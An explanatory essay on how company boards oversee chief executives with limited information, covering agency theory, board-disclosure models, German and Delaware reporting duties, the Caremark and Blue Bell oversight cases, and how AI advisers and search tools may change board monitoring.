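# How Boards Oversee Executives They Cannot Fully Observe, and What This Means for Overseeing AI

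## What a board is and what it is asked to oversee

A company's board of directors appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive (CEO), who runs the company day to day. The board also sets the CEO's pay and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders elect the directors, who answer to them for how the company fares. Most directors of large companies have other jobs and meet several times a year, so they are responsible for many decisions they did not see being made.

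### One board or two

In the United States and the United Kingdom a single board does all of this. The CEO normally has a seat on it, British boards usually add the finance director, and most of the other members come from outside the company. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and its law is the usual legal model. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives the management of a company's affairs to the board or to people working "under the direction of" the board. Sizeable companies rely on the second option, with directors choosing officers and leaving them to run the business. Holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms or another exception applies.

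Germany splits the board's job between two bodies. Shareholders elect a supervisory board, which appoints the management board, as Lexology's *Corporate Governance* (2022) explains. The lorry maker Daimler Truck says of its own structure that the supervisory board can also dismiss the managers and that nobody may sit on both bodies. In larger companies, employees' representatives also sit on the supervisory board. The management board runs the company "on its own responsibility", in the words of section 76 of LawEuro's *Stock Corporation Act* (2021), an English text of the German statute. The supervisory board may not manage the company itself, but certain kinds of transaction need its consent.

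An American CEO sits on the board that oversees her, and often chairs it. Germany's separate supervisory board has no executives as members, which makes it more independent of the managers but, if anything, more reliant on what they choose to tell it.

### The agency problem and the law's answer to it

Someone who acts for another person may pursue different aims and know more than that person does. Economists call this risk the agency problem. It arises twice in a company, because shareholders rely on directors to act for them and directors rely on the CEO.

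*The Separation of Ownership and Control* (Marks, 1999) notes that scholars generally attribute shareholders' weak position to scattered ownership. Suppose a shareholder with a thousandth of the shares spends 50,000 euros investigating the management. She pays the whole bill but receives only a thousandth of any gain, so the investigation would have to add 50 million euros to the company's value for her to break even. Nearly all shareholders therefore sensibly leave the monitoring to the board.

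The board then faces the same problem with the executive. Information asymmetry is the gap between what the executive knows and what the board knows. In *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) write that it arises because directors take no part in daily operations, and they warn that it can be severe.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called the costs of delegating decisions to managers "agency costs". Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explained that these include the expense of writing and enforcing contracts, as well as the value a company loses because perfect enforcement would cost more than it saved. A board that spent enough to catch every bad decision would be wasting the shareholders' money, so even a well-run company leaves some bad decisions uncaught.

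(The word "agency" is the economists' usage here. Stevelman and Haan, in *Boards in Information Governance*, point out that under American law directors are not the shareholders' agents at all. Their authority comes from statute, and the officers' authority comes from the board.)

The legal duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Courts have derived from the duty of loyalty a further duty to oversee management. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a guide that the state publishes, calls this rule the centrepiece of the state's corporation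 law.

According to the same guide, the duty of care requires directors to review only the information that is material to the decision in front of them. They should read management's papers critically, but a court will normally intervene only over gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful person in their position would do. A board can therefore satisfy the law while relying on second-hand information, provided it takes reasonable care with it.

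### Four steps of a decision

Fama and Jensen explain why a company might put people in charge who know less than the people they supervise. Much of what matters in a large organisation is "specific information", their term for detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. It makes sense to let the people who have this knowledge propose decisions and carry them out. But they bear only a small share of the losses if things go wrong, so somebody else should approve their proposals and check the results. An owner who runs her own small firm can do without these checks because she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

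Fama and Jensen accordingly divide any decision into four steps:

1. Initiation: people generate proposals for using the company's resources.
2. Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
3. Implementation: people carry out what the company has approved.
4. Monitoring: someone measures how the decision-makers performed and applies the rewards.

At the top of a company, executives handle the first and third steps, and the board handles the second and fourth. This separation is meant to prevent any one person from having exclusive control of all four steps for the same decision.

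A hypothetical case shows how much information reaches the board at each step. The CEO of a company that makes industrial pumps pays 400 million euros for the foundry that casts the pump housings, because she has heard that a rival is bidding for it.

The idea starts in March, when a banker mentions the rival over lunch. The CEO asks her finance team what the foundry might be worth. The team also considers signing a longer supply contract and bringing in a second foundry, but drops both within two weeks. The board sees none of this initiation, except perhaps a line in a monthly letter about "reviewing our supply base".

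In May the proposal comes up for ratification. The directors receive a thirty-page paper and a valuation from a bank that will earn a fee if the purchase goes through, and they have ninety minutes with the CEO. They see more at this step than at any other, and they can question her, demand a second valuation or refuse. Yet nearly all their information comes from the person who wants their approval. In the paper, the banker's lunchtime remark is described as "advanced interest from a competitor", and the two rejected alternatives are covered in a single paragraph. The rumour is given as the reason both to buy and to decide today.

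Management is again responsible for implementation. The board sees one slide a quarter while lawyers negotiate warranties, managers merge two order books, and the foundry's best engineer resigns.

A year later the board monitors the outcome by comparing the savings with those in the May paper, and it sets the CEO's bonus. Her own staff compiled most of the figures it sees, and the results depend on the price of iron and the state of the pump market as well as on her judgement. The board still can't tell whether the rival was ever going to bid for the foundry, because the purchase removed the best evidence by ending the rival's chance to make an offer.

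Suppose the CEO had wanted the foundry all along, perhaps because bigger companies pay their chiefs more, and the rumour just gave her a good argument. The May paper and the quarterly slides could be exactly the same. A director who reads them carefully learns what the CEO decided and what reason she gave, but needs another way to judge whether that was her real reason.

### How the board became a monitor

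Fama and Jensen thought the separation mostly worked, though the record of the decades before they wrote is less reassuring. When one executive seemed to dominate a company, they expected him more often to be good at working with its controls than at suppressing them, and they cited press reports of boards that had removed such executives.

The modern debate goes back to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), in which the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that control of large American companies had passed from shareholders to managers. Cheffins (2012), in *The History of Corporate Governance*, credits the book with setting the research agenda of American corporate law scholars for fifty years. The usual inference was that powerful executives would short-change shareholders unless regulation stopped them.

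For a long time, few people looked to the board for help. During the post-war boom, as Cheffins describes it, people expected directors to be collegial and support management, and directors usually did because top executives had so much say in choosing them. The typical board was a group of advisers that included the company's own bankers, lawyers and suppliers. A CEO who wanted candid advice had some reason to prefer such a board, because executives confide less in directors whose job is to judge them.

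Then in 1970 the Penn Central railway went bankrupt. Its directors had little idea how badly it was doing, and in the two years before the collapse they had approved more than 100 million dollars in dividends while the company's working capital drained away. In 1974 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American securities markets, brought proceedings against three of the outside directors. According to Cheffins, the SEC claimed that they had misrepresented the company's financial condition by failing to discover what its executives were doing. Outside directors had normally known little about such things, but their ignorance now looked like a fault.

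Myles Mace, a Harvard business professor, interviewed directors and executives for years, and reported in *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) that a board's advice very rarely reversed a decision management had made. Executives knew from experience that directors would not ask hard questions. A few years later, hundreds of American companies turned out to have paid bribes abroad or made illegal political contributions at home. Cheffins writes that few if any of the outside directors had known about the foreign payments, partly because companies had falsified their records. This was a separate problem from the one Mace described, because even a director who asked to see the books could have learned nothing about the payments.

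In 1976, the law professor Melvin Eisenberg proposed a "monitoring" board, whose main task would be to hold executives to account. Most of its directors would be independent of management. Companies quickly adopted the idea, at least formally. Gordon finds in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* that the share of independent directors on the boards of large public companies rose from about 20 per cent in 1950 to 75 per cent in 2005.

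Independent directors have less reason than insiders to protect the CEO, but they also have less knowledge with which to challenge her. Fama and Jensen had expected the most influential directors to be insiders because insiders hold the specific information. Stevelman and Haan go further and argue that the monitoring model discouraged directors from learning much about their companies, since they could rely on the share price and outside advisers instead. As an example of earlier practice, they cite Standard Oil of New Jersey, whose board met every week in 1945, though one company's practice is weak evidence of a general decline.

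Researchers disagree about how well boards have monitored executives. In *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms*, Lorsch (2013) writes that his research in the 1980s found directors behaving more like "pawns" than the "potentates" the law intended. He sees significant improvement since then, although many boards still struggled to meet the law's expectations. Gilson and Gordon are more pessimistic in *Board 3.0*, describing a recurring pattern in which talented boards fail to monitor effectively and reformers respond by asking the same boards to do more. They argue that companies have outgrown the 1976 model. J.P. Morgan, for example, was a far smaller and simpler bank to oversee in 1976 than JPMorgan Chase is now.

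### What boards use instead of direct sight

Since the directors of the pump company cannot sit in on the CEO's lunches, they rely on proxy mechanisms. A proxy mechanism is an arrangement that gives an overseer evidence about a decision in place of direct sight of it. People now cite the ones that boards use as a model for overseeing AI systems. The main ones are:

- management reports, the papers and figures that executives prepare for the board;
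- internal audit, a unit inside the company that tests its controls and records and reports to the board as well as to management;
- minutes, the approved written summary of what a meeting considered and decided;
- the duty to explain, which obliges decision-makers to give their reasons and face questions about them;
- public disclosure, the accounts and statements that a company publishes, with executives certifying them and an outside auditor examining the accounts;
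- consequences, such as dismissal, lost pay or prosecution, for executives whose misconduct comes to light.

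## Why boards never saw everything a chief executive did

The pump company's directors were not at the lunch where a banker told the CEO about a rival bid for the foundry. They didn't have time to attend every lunch she had, she had reasons not to tell them about this one, and her decisions might have got worse if they had been there. More directors or better software would help with the shortage of time, but wouldn't make an executive want to be candid.

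### What a director has time to watch

Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School recorded and analysed the schedules of 27 chief executives over 12 years, according to *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time* (Moore, 2018). The CEOs worked an average of 62.5 hours a week, BloombergQuint reported. That is 3,250 hours a year, or slightly fewer allowing for holidays, when they still worked an average of 2.4 hours a day.

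An independent director of an American company spends a little more than 300 hours a year on the job, according to a National Association of Corporate Directors survey cited in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025). Sikora adds that the figure was below 250 a decade earlier. The CEO works nearly 11 hours for every hour a director does.

Other surveys give slightly different ratios. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found that directors of American public companies averaged 242 hours, a ratio of 13 to 1. Another edition of its survey reported 321 hours, or 10 to 1. Directors estimate their own hours in these surveys, and Spencer Stuart counts travel to meetings as board work. The 27 CEOs are not a random sample, because all of them had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives. The data therefore support only a rough ratio, between about 10 to 1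 and 13 to 1.

The CEOs spent 72 per cent of their working time in meetings, or about 2,340 hours a year. A director who used all her 300 hours to sit in on those meetings would see about an eighth of them and have no time left to read anything. She would also miss everything the CEO had delegated.

But a shortage of hours can't be the whole explanation. Boards of large American companies have about ten members, who together have 3,000 hours a year. That is enough for one director to attend every meeting the CEO holds, with 66 hours each left for other work. A company could also pay someone to follow the CEO all year, and the salary would be tiny compared with the price of a 400-million-euro foundry. Companies don't do this, so presumably they expect it to achieve little or to do some harm.

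Nobody can directly inspect another person's reasons. An observer at the lunch would have heard the banker's rumour and seen the CEO take an interest, but he would not have learned whether the rumour was her real reason for buying the foundry. If he asked her, she might not be sure herself how much it had counted. He could only compare her answer with other evidence, such as whether she had tried to buy a foundry before and what she stood to gain from running a bigger company.

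### Why a tougher board may hear less

Directors get much of their information from the CEO, so it matters whether she wants to share it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) models her choice mathematically.

In their model, the board has two jobs. It advises the CEO, who likes advice because it improves her projects and leaves her in charge. It also monitors her, which in the model means trying to take the choice of project away from her. She dislikes monitoring because she values control and prefers somewhat different projects from the ones that suit shareholders. Adams and Ferreira quote an article by Joseph Bower, who thought that formally overruling a CEO amounted to firing her. His example was Coca-Cola, where the board overruled Douglas Daft. Daft kept his job but, in Bower's view, had much less power afterwards.

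The model runs as follows:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. A more independent board finds it less costly to stand up to the CEO.
2. The CEO learns which group of possible projects is worth investigating, and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the directors find out without her.
3. The directors have time to investigate only one group. If they know which one matters, they discover the best project in it. They also decide how hard to press for control.
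4. If they win control, they choose the project. If they don't, they advise the CEO and she chooses.

A CEO who tells the board what she knows gets better advice but is more likely to lose control. A board that knows nothing gives useless advice, but it also has less reason to take over, because it would be guessing which project is right.

Write *U* for the uncertainty about the best project when the board knows nothing, and *V* for the smaller uncertainty that remains after well-informed advice. Let *I* be the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* the value that the CEO places on control. She shares her information when

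(*U* − *V*) + *I* × *V* × (*V* − *b*) ≥ 0.

The first bracket is her gain from better advice. *I* × *V* is the extra chance of losing control that comes from talking to the board. The last bracket is the net effect on her of losing control. She would give up *b* but gain *V*, because a well-informed board would at least choose without error. If she values control more than that gain, the total falls as the board becomes more independent. If she values control highly enough, the total turns negative above some level of independence, and she stops telling the board anything.

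The best board for shareholders depends on how much the CEO cares about control. If she cares little, they can appoint a fully independent board and she will still confide in it. If she cares more, they may do better with a friendlier board that she is willing to talk to. If she cares a great deal, only a very weak board would keep her talking, so they may prefer a tough one and accept that she won't confide in it. A board full of the CEO's friends could therefore be good for shareholders or a sign that she controls it, and an outsider can't tell which from the list of members.

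A board would struggle to punish a CEO for withholding information because, as Adams and Ferreira argue, part-time directors may not know what information they need. The pump company's directors could hardly have asked about a lunch they had never heard of. Sometimes the CEO has nothing to report, and a board that penalised silence would penalise her then too.

Adams and Ferreira think two-tier systems ease the problem, because a CEO can take advice from one body without making it easier for the other to monitor her. In their model, rules that make boards more independent can harm shareholders under a single board but not under a two-tier system. They suggest that an audit committee, the group of directors that oversees financial reporting, achieves some of the same separation within a single board.

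All of this is theory. Adams and Ferreira did not estimate how independent a real board has to be before its CEO stops sharing information with it, and the effect depends heavily on how much she minds losing control.

### A CEO with a private AI adviser

The CEO in that model talks to the board because she wants its advice, so she has less reason to talk to it if she can get good advice elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) analyzes what happens when the other source is an AI system.

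Ferreira and Li describe a CEO who looks for deals and has to assess each one. She can assess half of them correctly on her own and could use the board's help with the rest. Asking for help is risky, because directors take it as a sign of limited ability and become more likely to replace her. An AI system that could solve 40 per cent of the problems she can't would reduce the cases where she needs the board from 50 in 100 to 30. Ferreira and Li stress that consulting the system is private and costs almost nothing, unlike older sources of outside advice.

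As the system improves, the chief executive asks the board for help less often. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, to make her more willing to talk. She is then less likely to be dismissed, so they can pay her less. The lower pay offsets her greater job security, but the company loses value because it keeps some chief executives it should have replaced.

AI can also help the CEO use her own knowledge better, which raises the company's value in the model. It still leads to a friendlier board. Because she is more productive, shareholders can get the same effort for lower pay, but lower pay gives her less reason to be open with directors. Ferreira and Li therefore draw no general conclusion about whether a CEO's use of AI is good for the company, but they predict weaker monitoring in both cases.

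They offer no data on whether real CEOs with AI advisers confide less in their boards. They cite an international survey in which AI use by top executives rose by more than half in 2025, with CEOs using it more often than other executives. They also cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped admitting when they did not know something. These people answered far more questions, got them right less often and felt more confident. If executives react the same way, some will fail to consult the board because they don't notice that they need to. A friendlier board would not help these executives, because they are not keeping quiet out of fear of the directors.

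### When watching makes decisions worse

Suppose the board could see everything the CEO did, at no cost and with the CEO's full cooperation. Economists have reason to expect this to help, because Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when employers are trying to make someone work harder and can tie pay to whatever they observe, extra information about the worker never hurts them.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models people who care about their reputation and whose pay does not depend on what their employer observes. It separates information about what someone did from information about how it turned out. In the model, seeing results helps, but seeing actions can do harm. Prat's numerical example works as follows when applied to pumps.

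The company receives eight orders. Four of them need pumps made of a new alloy, and four need the old one. The wrong alloy fails. Able executives handle half the orders and weak executives handle the other half, with both kinds of order split evenly between them. An able executive always recognises an order that needs the new alloy, but if it needs the old one her hunch is no better than a coin toss. A weak executive's hunch is always a coin toss. Nobody knows whether she is able or weak. If they all follow their hunches, they get these results:

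| | Right on orders needing the new alloy | Right on orders needing the old alloy | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able executives | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Weak executives | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| All executives | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 8 |

If the board learns only whether the pumps worked, an executive who wants to look able should try to be right. So she follows her hunch, and the company gets five out of eight orders right. The board also learns a little about who is able, because able executives succeed more often.

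Now suppose the board can see which alloy each executive chose. An executive who picks the old alloy for an order that needed the new one reveals that she is weak, because able executives never make that mistake. Wrongly picking the new alloy doesn't reveal this, because able executives do it just as often as weak ones. So an executive whose hunch favours the old alloy chooses the new one anyway. Once they all do this, the company gets only four orders in eight right, and the board can't tell able executives from weak ones because they all choose the new alloy every time.

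The result holds only if choosing the new alloy makes an executive look clever. If able executives were equally good at recognising both kinds of order, neither choice would look better than the other and watching would do no harm. Prat also found that executives who know something about their own ability are less inclined to conform, although his main results still hold. Economists have since looked for this kind of conformity in transcripts of the Federal Reserve's meetings.

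His model also leaves out the main reason for watching executives' actions, which is that some executives are dishonest. Nobody in the model wants to pay a bribe, or to buy a foundry to justify a bigger salary. A board that saw only the results might discover such a decision too late or never. The model is more relevant to the many ordinary judgements a CEO makes each week, where the main danger is that she will ignore what she thinks and do what a confident CEO is supposed to do.

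Occasional glimpses of what someone did can mislead too. When Prat was writing, American investment funds had to publish their holdings every six months. A fund manager could rearrange the portfolio shortly before each reporting date and change it back afterwards, which the industry calls window dressing. The CEO of the pump company could do something similar in the weeks before a board meeting.

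### A board that decides has nobody to check it

A board that saw everything would also find it hard to stay out of management's decisions. If a director had gone to the lunch, she might have asked the banker about the price, said that the foundry sounded like a good fit and suggested a second valuation. By the time the proposal reached the board in May, she would be the CEO's partner in a purchase she was supposed to question. She would be partly approving her own idea, and a year later she would be judging whether it had worked.

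Fama and Jensen's separation of the four steps is meant to prevent this. German law makes the separation compulsory, because section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act forbids a company to transfer management to its supervisory board. American and British law don't require this division between two bodies, so directors there must decide for themselves when a question has become an instruction.

Directors who are independent of management know less about the business, and how much this matters depends on the company. The effect is hard to measure by comparing companies with many outside directors to companies with few, because companies choose their own boards. A company already in trouble might bring in outsiders, who would then seem to have caused the trouble.

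*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examined what happened when American companies had to add outside directors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules forced some companies to do this whether or not they wanted to. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and got worse where information was hard to get. The study also found that companies tend to choose their boards as if they understood this.

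A rule that requires more outsiders everywhere can therefore help some companies and harm others, even if it makes little difference on average. The finding fits Adams and Ferreira's theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Duchin and colleagues point out that poorly informed directors may push a company into unprofitable projects. Directors could do that even if the CEO told them everything she could, because some businesses are hard to explain to people who visit a few times a year.

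### Information that does not come through the CEO

So far the board has mostly waited for the CEO to tell it things. Stevelman and Haan object to treating this as inevitable. They say that reform proposals still presume boards to be "informationally captured and largely passive", and they want directors to help decide what a company measures and how the results travel through it, which they call information governance. They think this is already happening, most visibly in audit committees, which have a much larger role in financial reporting than they used to.

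At the pump company, directors could insist on seeing the full analysis of the alternatives management rejected for every large purchase. They could also have the savings figures sent straight from the accounting system, so that the CEO's office couldn't edit them first. Neither step would need new technology. Directors also generally have a legal right to inspect the company's records, though it is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

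AI might help boards see more. Larcker and colleagues describe a tool that could search all the data a company holds and answer a director's questions about it, giving her access to practically everything management can see. It could also suggest questions based on the agenda, and the audit committee could use similar tools to look for weak controls and possible fraud. They think boards need the help, and cite a 2004 study by the accounting firm Deloitte that found a surprising gap between the information directors considered important and the information they received.

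If such tools make information easier to get, the findings of Duchin and colleagues suggest that outside directors should become more useful. Similarly, in Adams and Ferreira's model, directors who can often find things out for themselves depend less on the CEO's goodwill, so shareholders can more easily choose a tough board, even if the CEO tells it less.

But executives can use the same technology. Larcker and colleagues expect them to rehearse their presentations with an AI system and ask it to find the weaknesses before the directors do. When Ferreira and Li gave both the board and the CEO an AI system, monitoring recovered only partly. To reverse the decline, AI had to improve the directors' skills considerably more than the CEO's, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

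Directors might not save time either. According to Larcker and colleagues, companies that now give their boards much more information report that meetings take longer to prepare for, because everyone expects directors to know more. A director would also have to spend some of her 300 hours a year checking the tool's answers, since AI systems make mistakes and do not always indicate when they lack an answer. She might also find warnings that she is legally obliged to follow up, which is one reason Larcker and colleagues think some boards will not want unlimited access. They also worry that directors with this much information will start to act like managers.

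Boards have little experience with AI that could settle the matter. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey of members of the Society for Corporate Governance that spring, describes boards' own use of AI as "comparatively new, uneven, and still maturing".

Even a flawless search tool could find only what someone had recorded. At the pump company, it would probably find the bank's valuation and the finance team's work on the two alternatives, which the May paper summarized in one paragraph. That would be an improvement on what the directors had. But it would not reveal the lunch unless the CEO or one of her staff had written it down, and a CEO who knew that directors could search her files might make fewer notes.

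## Management reports to the board

Before each meeting, managers send the directors a board pack, a bundle of trading figures, project updates and proposals for approval. A director with 300 hours a year can't read everything the company records, so others choose what goes into the pack, mostly the people whose work the board is judging.

### From the foundry floor to the boardroom

Suppose the pump company now owns its foundry, which casts 10,000 pump housings a month. Inspectors reject 300 of them, including 100 of the 500 high-pressure housings made for chemical works, or one in five. The inspectors log the date, furnace and defect for each reject, and they suspect a new supply of moulding sand.

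The foundry's manager sends the head of manufacturing a monthly report with a single reject rate, 3 per cent. The company's limit is 4 per cent, so he adds no comment and leaves out the product lines and the theory about the sand. The head of manufacturing combines the foundry's figures with those of the company's other plants, which reject 600 parts in 30,000. The overall rate is 2.25 per cent, and the foundry's own rate no longer appears. Finance staff put the overall rate on a page with 19 other indicators and colour it green. The CEO reads the pack before it goes to the directors and decides which indicators need a paragraph of explanation, and she has no reason to pick a green one.

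At the meeting, manufacturing gets ten minutes on an agenda that the CEO helped to draw up. The directors spend that time on two red indicators. A director could ask whether the reject rate differs between products, but nothing on the page would prompt them to. Afterwards the company secretary, who organises the board's work, lists the points directors wanted to know more about, and managers report back on those. The faulty housings aren't on the list because no director has heard of them.

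Nobody in this chain lied, and everyone had good reason to shorten what they received, but a dishonest foundry manager could have sent the same report.

Managers who write a proposal also want a particular answer from the board. Their paper on the 400-million-euro purchase would contain the price, the bank's valuation, the expected savings, the financing, a list of risks and a recommendation to approve. It would omit the finance team's calculations for the two rejected alternatives, any doubts the team had, and the fact that the rumour of a rival bid began at a lunch.

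### What German managers must report

German law doesn't leave the contents of these reports entirely to the managers. Section 90 of the Stock Corporation Act, in the English translation that juris publishes, obliges the management board to report to the supervisory board on four subjects:

| Subject | When |
|---|---|
| Business policy and planning, including finance, investment and staff, with reasons for any departure from earlier targets | At least once a year, and without delay if circumstances change |
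| Profitability, especially the return on equity | At the meeting that considers the annual accounts |
| The course of business, especially sales, and the company's situation | At least once a quarter |
| Transactions that may significantly affect profitability or liquidity | If possible, early enough for the supervisory board to give its view first |

Managers must also tell the supervisory board's chair about other important events, and the chair must tell the other members by the next meeting. Reports must be "conscientious and faithful". They should normally be in writing, except for those on important events.

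The foundry purchase would fall under the last row, so the supervisory board should have heard about it before anyone signed. The board might also have been able to stop the deal, because it can require its consent for large acquisitions. If it refuses consent, the managers can ask the shareholders to overrule it, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

The supervisory board can demand a further report on the company's affairs at any time. A single member can also demand one, but it goes to the whole board, so no member can use this right to investigate privately. Under section 111(2), the board may also inspect and audit the company's books, records and assets, including cash and warehouse goods. It can send one of its members or hire an expert. At the pump company, an inspection could reveal the foundry's log of rejected housings, which no report to the board would include, but the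 board would first need some reason to look there.

A GmbH is the private limited company that many smaller German businesses use. Its managers have to report to a supervisory board only when the board asks, according to *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), lecture slides from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU).

The supervisory board of a stock corporation cannot simply wait for management's reports either. *Urteil II ZR 78/24* (2025), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, concerned a small insurance broker that had done no business in 2013 and 2014. From April 2015 its executive used the company to buy land at forced auctions and resell it, which the company's by-laws did not allow. One customer bought two properties that the company could not transfer to him. He won a judgment against the company but recovered only part of his money, so he took over the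 company's legal claims against the chair of its supervisory board.

Since late 2012, the chair had overseen the executive only by asking whether everything was all right when they happened to meet in the street or at the local baker's, and the executive said it was. A lower court thought the chair had breached his duty but had not caused the loss. It reasoned that with so little activity, he only had to check the accounts and bank statements at the end of each year, and both sales had already happened by the end of 2015.

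The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed. It held that the quarterly report is compulsory even for a company with no business, and that neither the by-laws, the shareholders nor the supervisory board itself can waive it. Managers must deliver it without being asked. If they don't, each member of the supervisory board must press for it, and the chair should have started pressing by mid-2013. The other two members had resigned, leaving the board unable to pass resolutions, but the court thought this called for more attention from him. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether proper reports would have prevented the loss.

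The court also explained why a conversation at the baker's does not count as a report. An executive who answers a casual question has no reason to think he is giving a formal account that he could be liable for if it is false. In this case, nobody knew what the executive had based his answers on either. An executive can also lie in writing, but then he has committed himself to a statement that someone can check.

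Managers need four to six weeks to prepare a formal report, according to legal commentaries that the Bundesgerichtshof cites. The report for January to March might therefore arrive in mid-May, when a problem that began on January 1 is more than four months old.

### What American directors may take on trust

Delaware has no such timetable, and boards there largely decide what information they receive. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on an outside expert if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and if the expert was chosen with reasonable care.

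Unlike Australian directors, Delaware directors do not have to investigate an expert's report themselves, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). But the report must be worth relying on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known case on this point, Delaware's Supreme Court refused to protect directors who had approved the sale of their company after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive.

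The pump company's directors would probably be safer, because they had a long paper and time to question the CEO. Management's choice of the bank would not necessarily matter, because the statute allows someone to select the expert "on behalf of the corporation". But the bank's fee depended on the purchase going through, and directors who knew this would have to consider it to claim good faith.

Without a rule like this, boards could hardly function, because directors would have to redo the work of everyone who reports to them. The rule also means that a false report can harm the company without the directors being to blame.

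### The duty to have a reporting system

Section 141(e) helps directors who receive reports. The Delaware courts dealt separately with directors who receive none, and were lenient at first. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees of an equipment manufacturer had fixed prices with its competitors, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that directors with no cause for suspicion could trust their employees and did not have to set up a "system of espionage".

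*Caremark* (1996) increased the legal risk for directors who stayed uninformed. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors had to satisfy themselves in good faith that the company's reporting system was adequate "in concept and design" to bring them the right information in time. They could decide how detailed the system should be, and he did not expect them to know everything about a large business. He expected few shareholders to win lawsuits over poor oversight, because only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith needed to hold a director liable.

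Allen was only approving a settlement, so it mattered that the state's Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The court held that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. A Delaware company can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid 50 million dollars in fines and penalties after employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering, but the board had put considerable effort into a compliance programme and received regular reports on it.

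For years, courts often dismissed claims that directors had failed in their oversight duties because the board could point to some kind of monitoring system. Then shareholders of an ice cream company sued its directors, alleging that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most obvious risk.

### Blue Bell

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) describes what allegedly happened at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made little besides ice cream. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, had to decide only whether the case could go ahead, so he took his facts from the shareholder's complaint and the company documents it relied on, and drew reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour.

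Paul Kruse ran the company, as his father and grandfather had before him. From 2009, inspectors repeatedly found poor hygiene in its three plants. In Texas, they found condensation dripping into empty cartons. Ten months later they found dripping again, along with a spider's web near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014 for listeria, a bacterium that can kill people who eat contaminated food.

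The reports on these problems went to management and, according to the complaint, no further. An outside laboratory reported presumptive positive results from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014. The minutes of the board's 29 January meeting do not mention them. More positive tests followed in April. At that month's meeting the directors discussed plant operations "briefly" and heard about a good report from a Texas environmental agency. In September the head of operations told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. This was the only discussion of food safety in the minutes before the recall.

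In February 2015 the Texas health department notified Blue Bell that it had found listeria in the company's products. The board met six days later and did not discuss listeria. The company's own swabs at the Texas plant also tested positive that day. The board first discussed the problem on 25 February, two days after a limited recall had begun. A month later, while health officials were investigating a link to infections in Kansas, the directors passed a resolution supporting the CEO and his staff. They left the response to management and held no extra emergency meetings.

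On 20 April, Blue Bell recalled all its products. Eight people had fallen ill and three of them had died. The company closed all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to bring in a new investor on terms that diluted the existing shareholders.

The directors replied that Blue Bell did have controls. It had a safety manual, it commissioned audits, regulators inspected the plants, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company cases, agreed. It thought the shareholder was really complaining that the system had worked badly, which is not enough for a claim under *Caremark*.

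The Supreme Court reversed this decision because all those controls operated within management. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no protocol requiring managers to pass on safety reports, so the directors heard only what managers chose to mention. Strine pointed out that managers bring up some operational matter at practically every board meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if that were enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for this company, and the board had to make a good-faith effort to find out about it. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

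Strine said that the court was not judging how well a reporting system works, so boards still do not have to make sure the truth reaches them. He listed earlier cases that shareholders had lost. In one, General Motors had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the argument that a better system might have saved lives failed. In another, managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of share options from the audit committee, and the directors were not liable for being deceived.

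Two later decisions by the Court of Chancery extended the duty. The first, in 2021, allowed a claim to proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, in which 346 people died. As at Blue Bell, the board allegedly had no committee responsible for safety and relied on managers to raise the subject. Because Boeing was a huge company with many products, the decision made it harder to treat *Marchand* as a rule only for small food companies. The court also held that the first crash was a warning, to which the directors had allegedly failed to respond properly.

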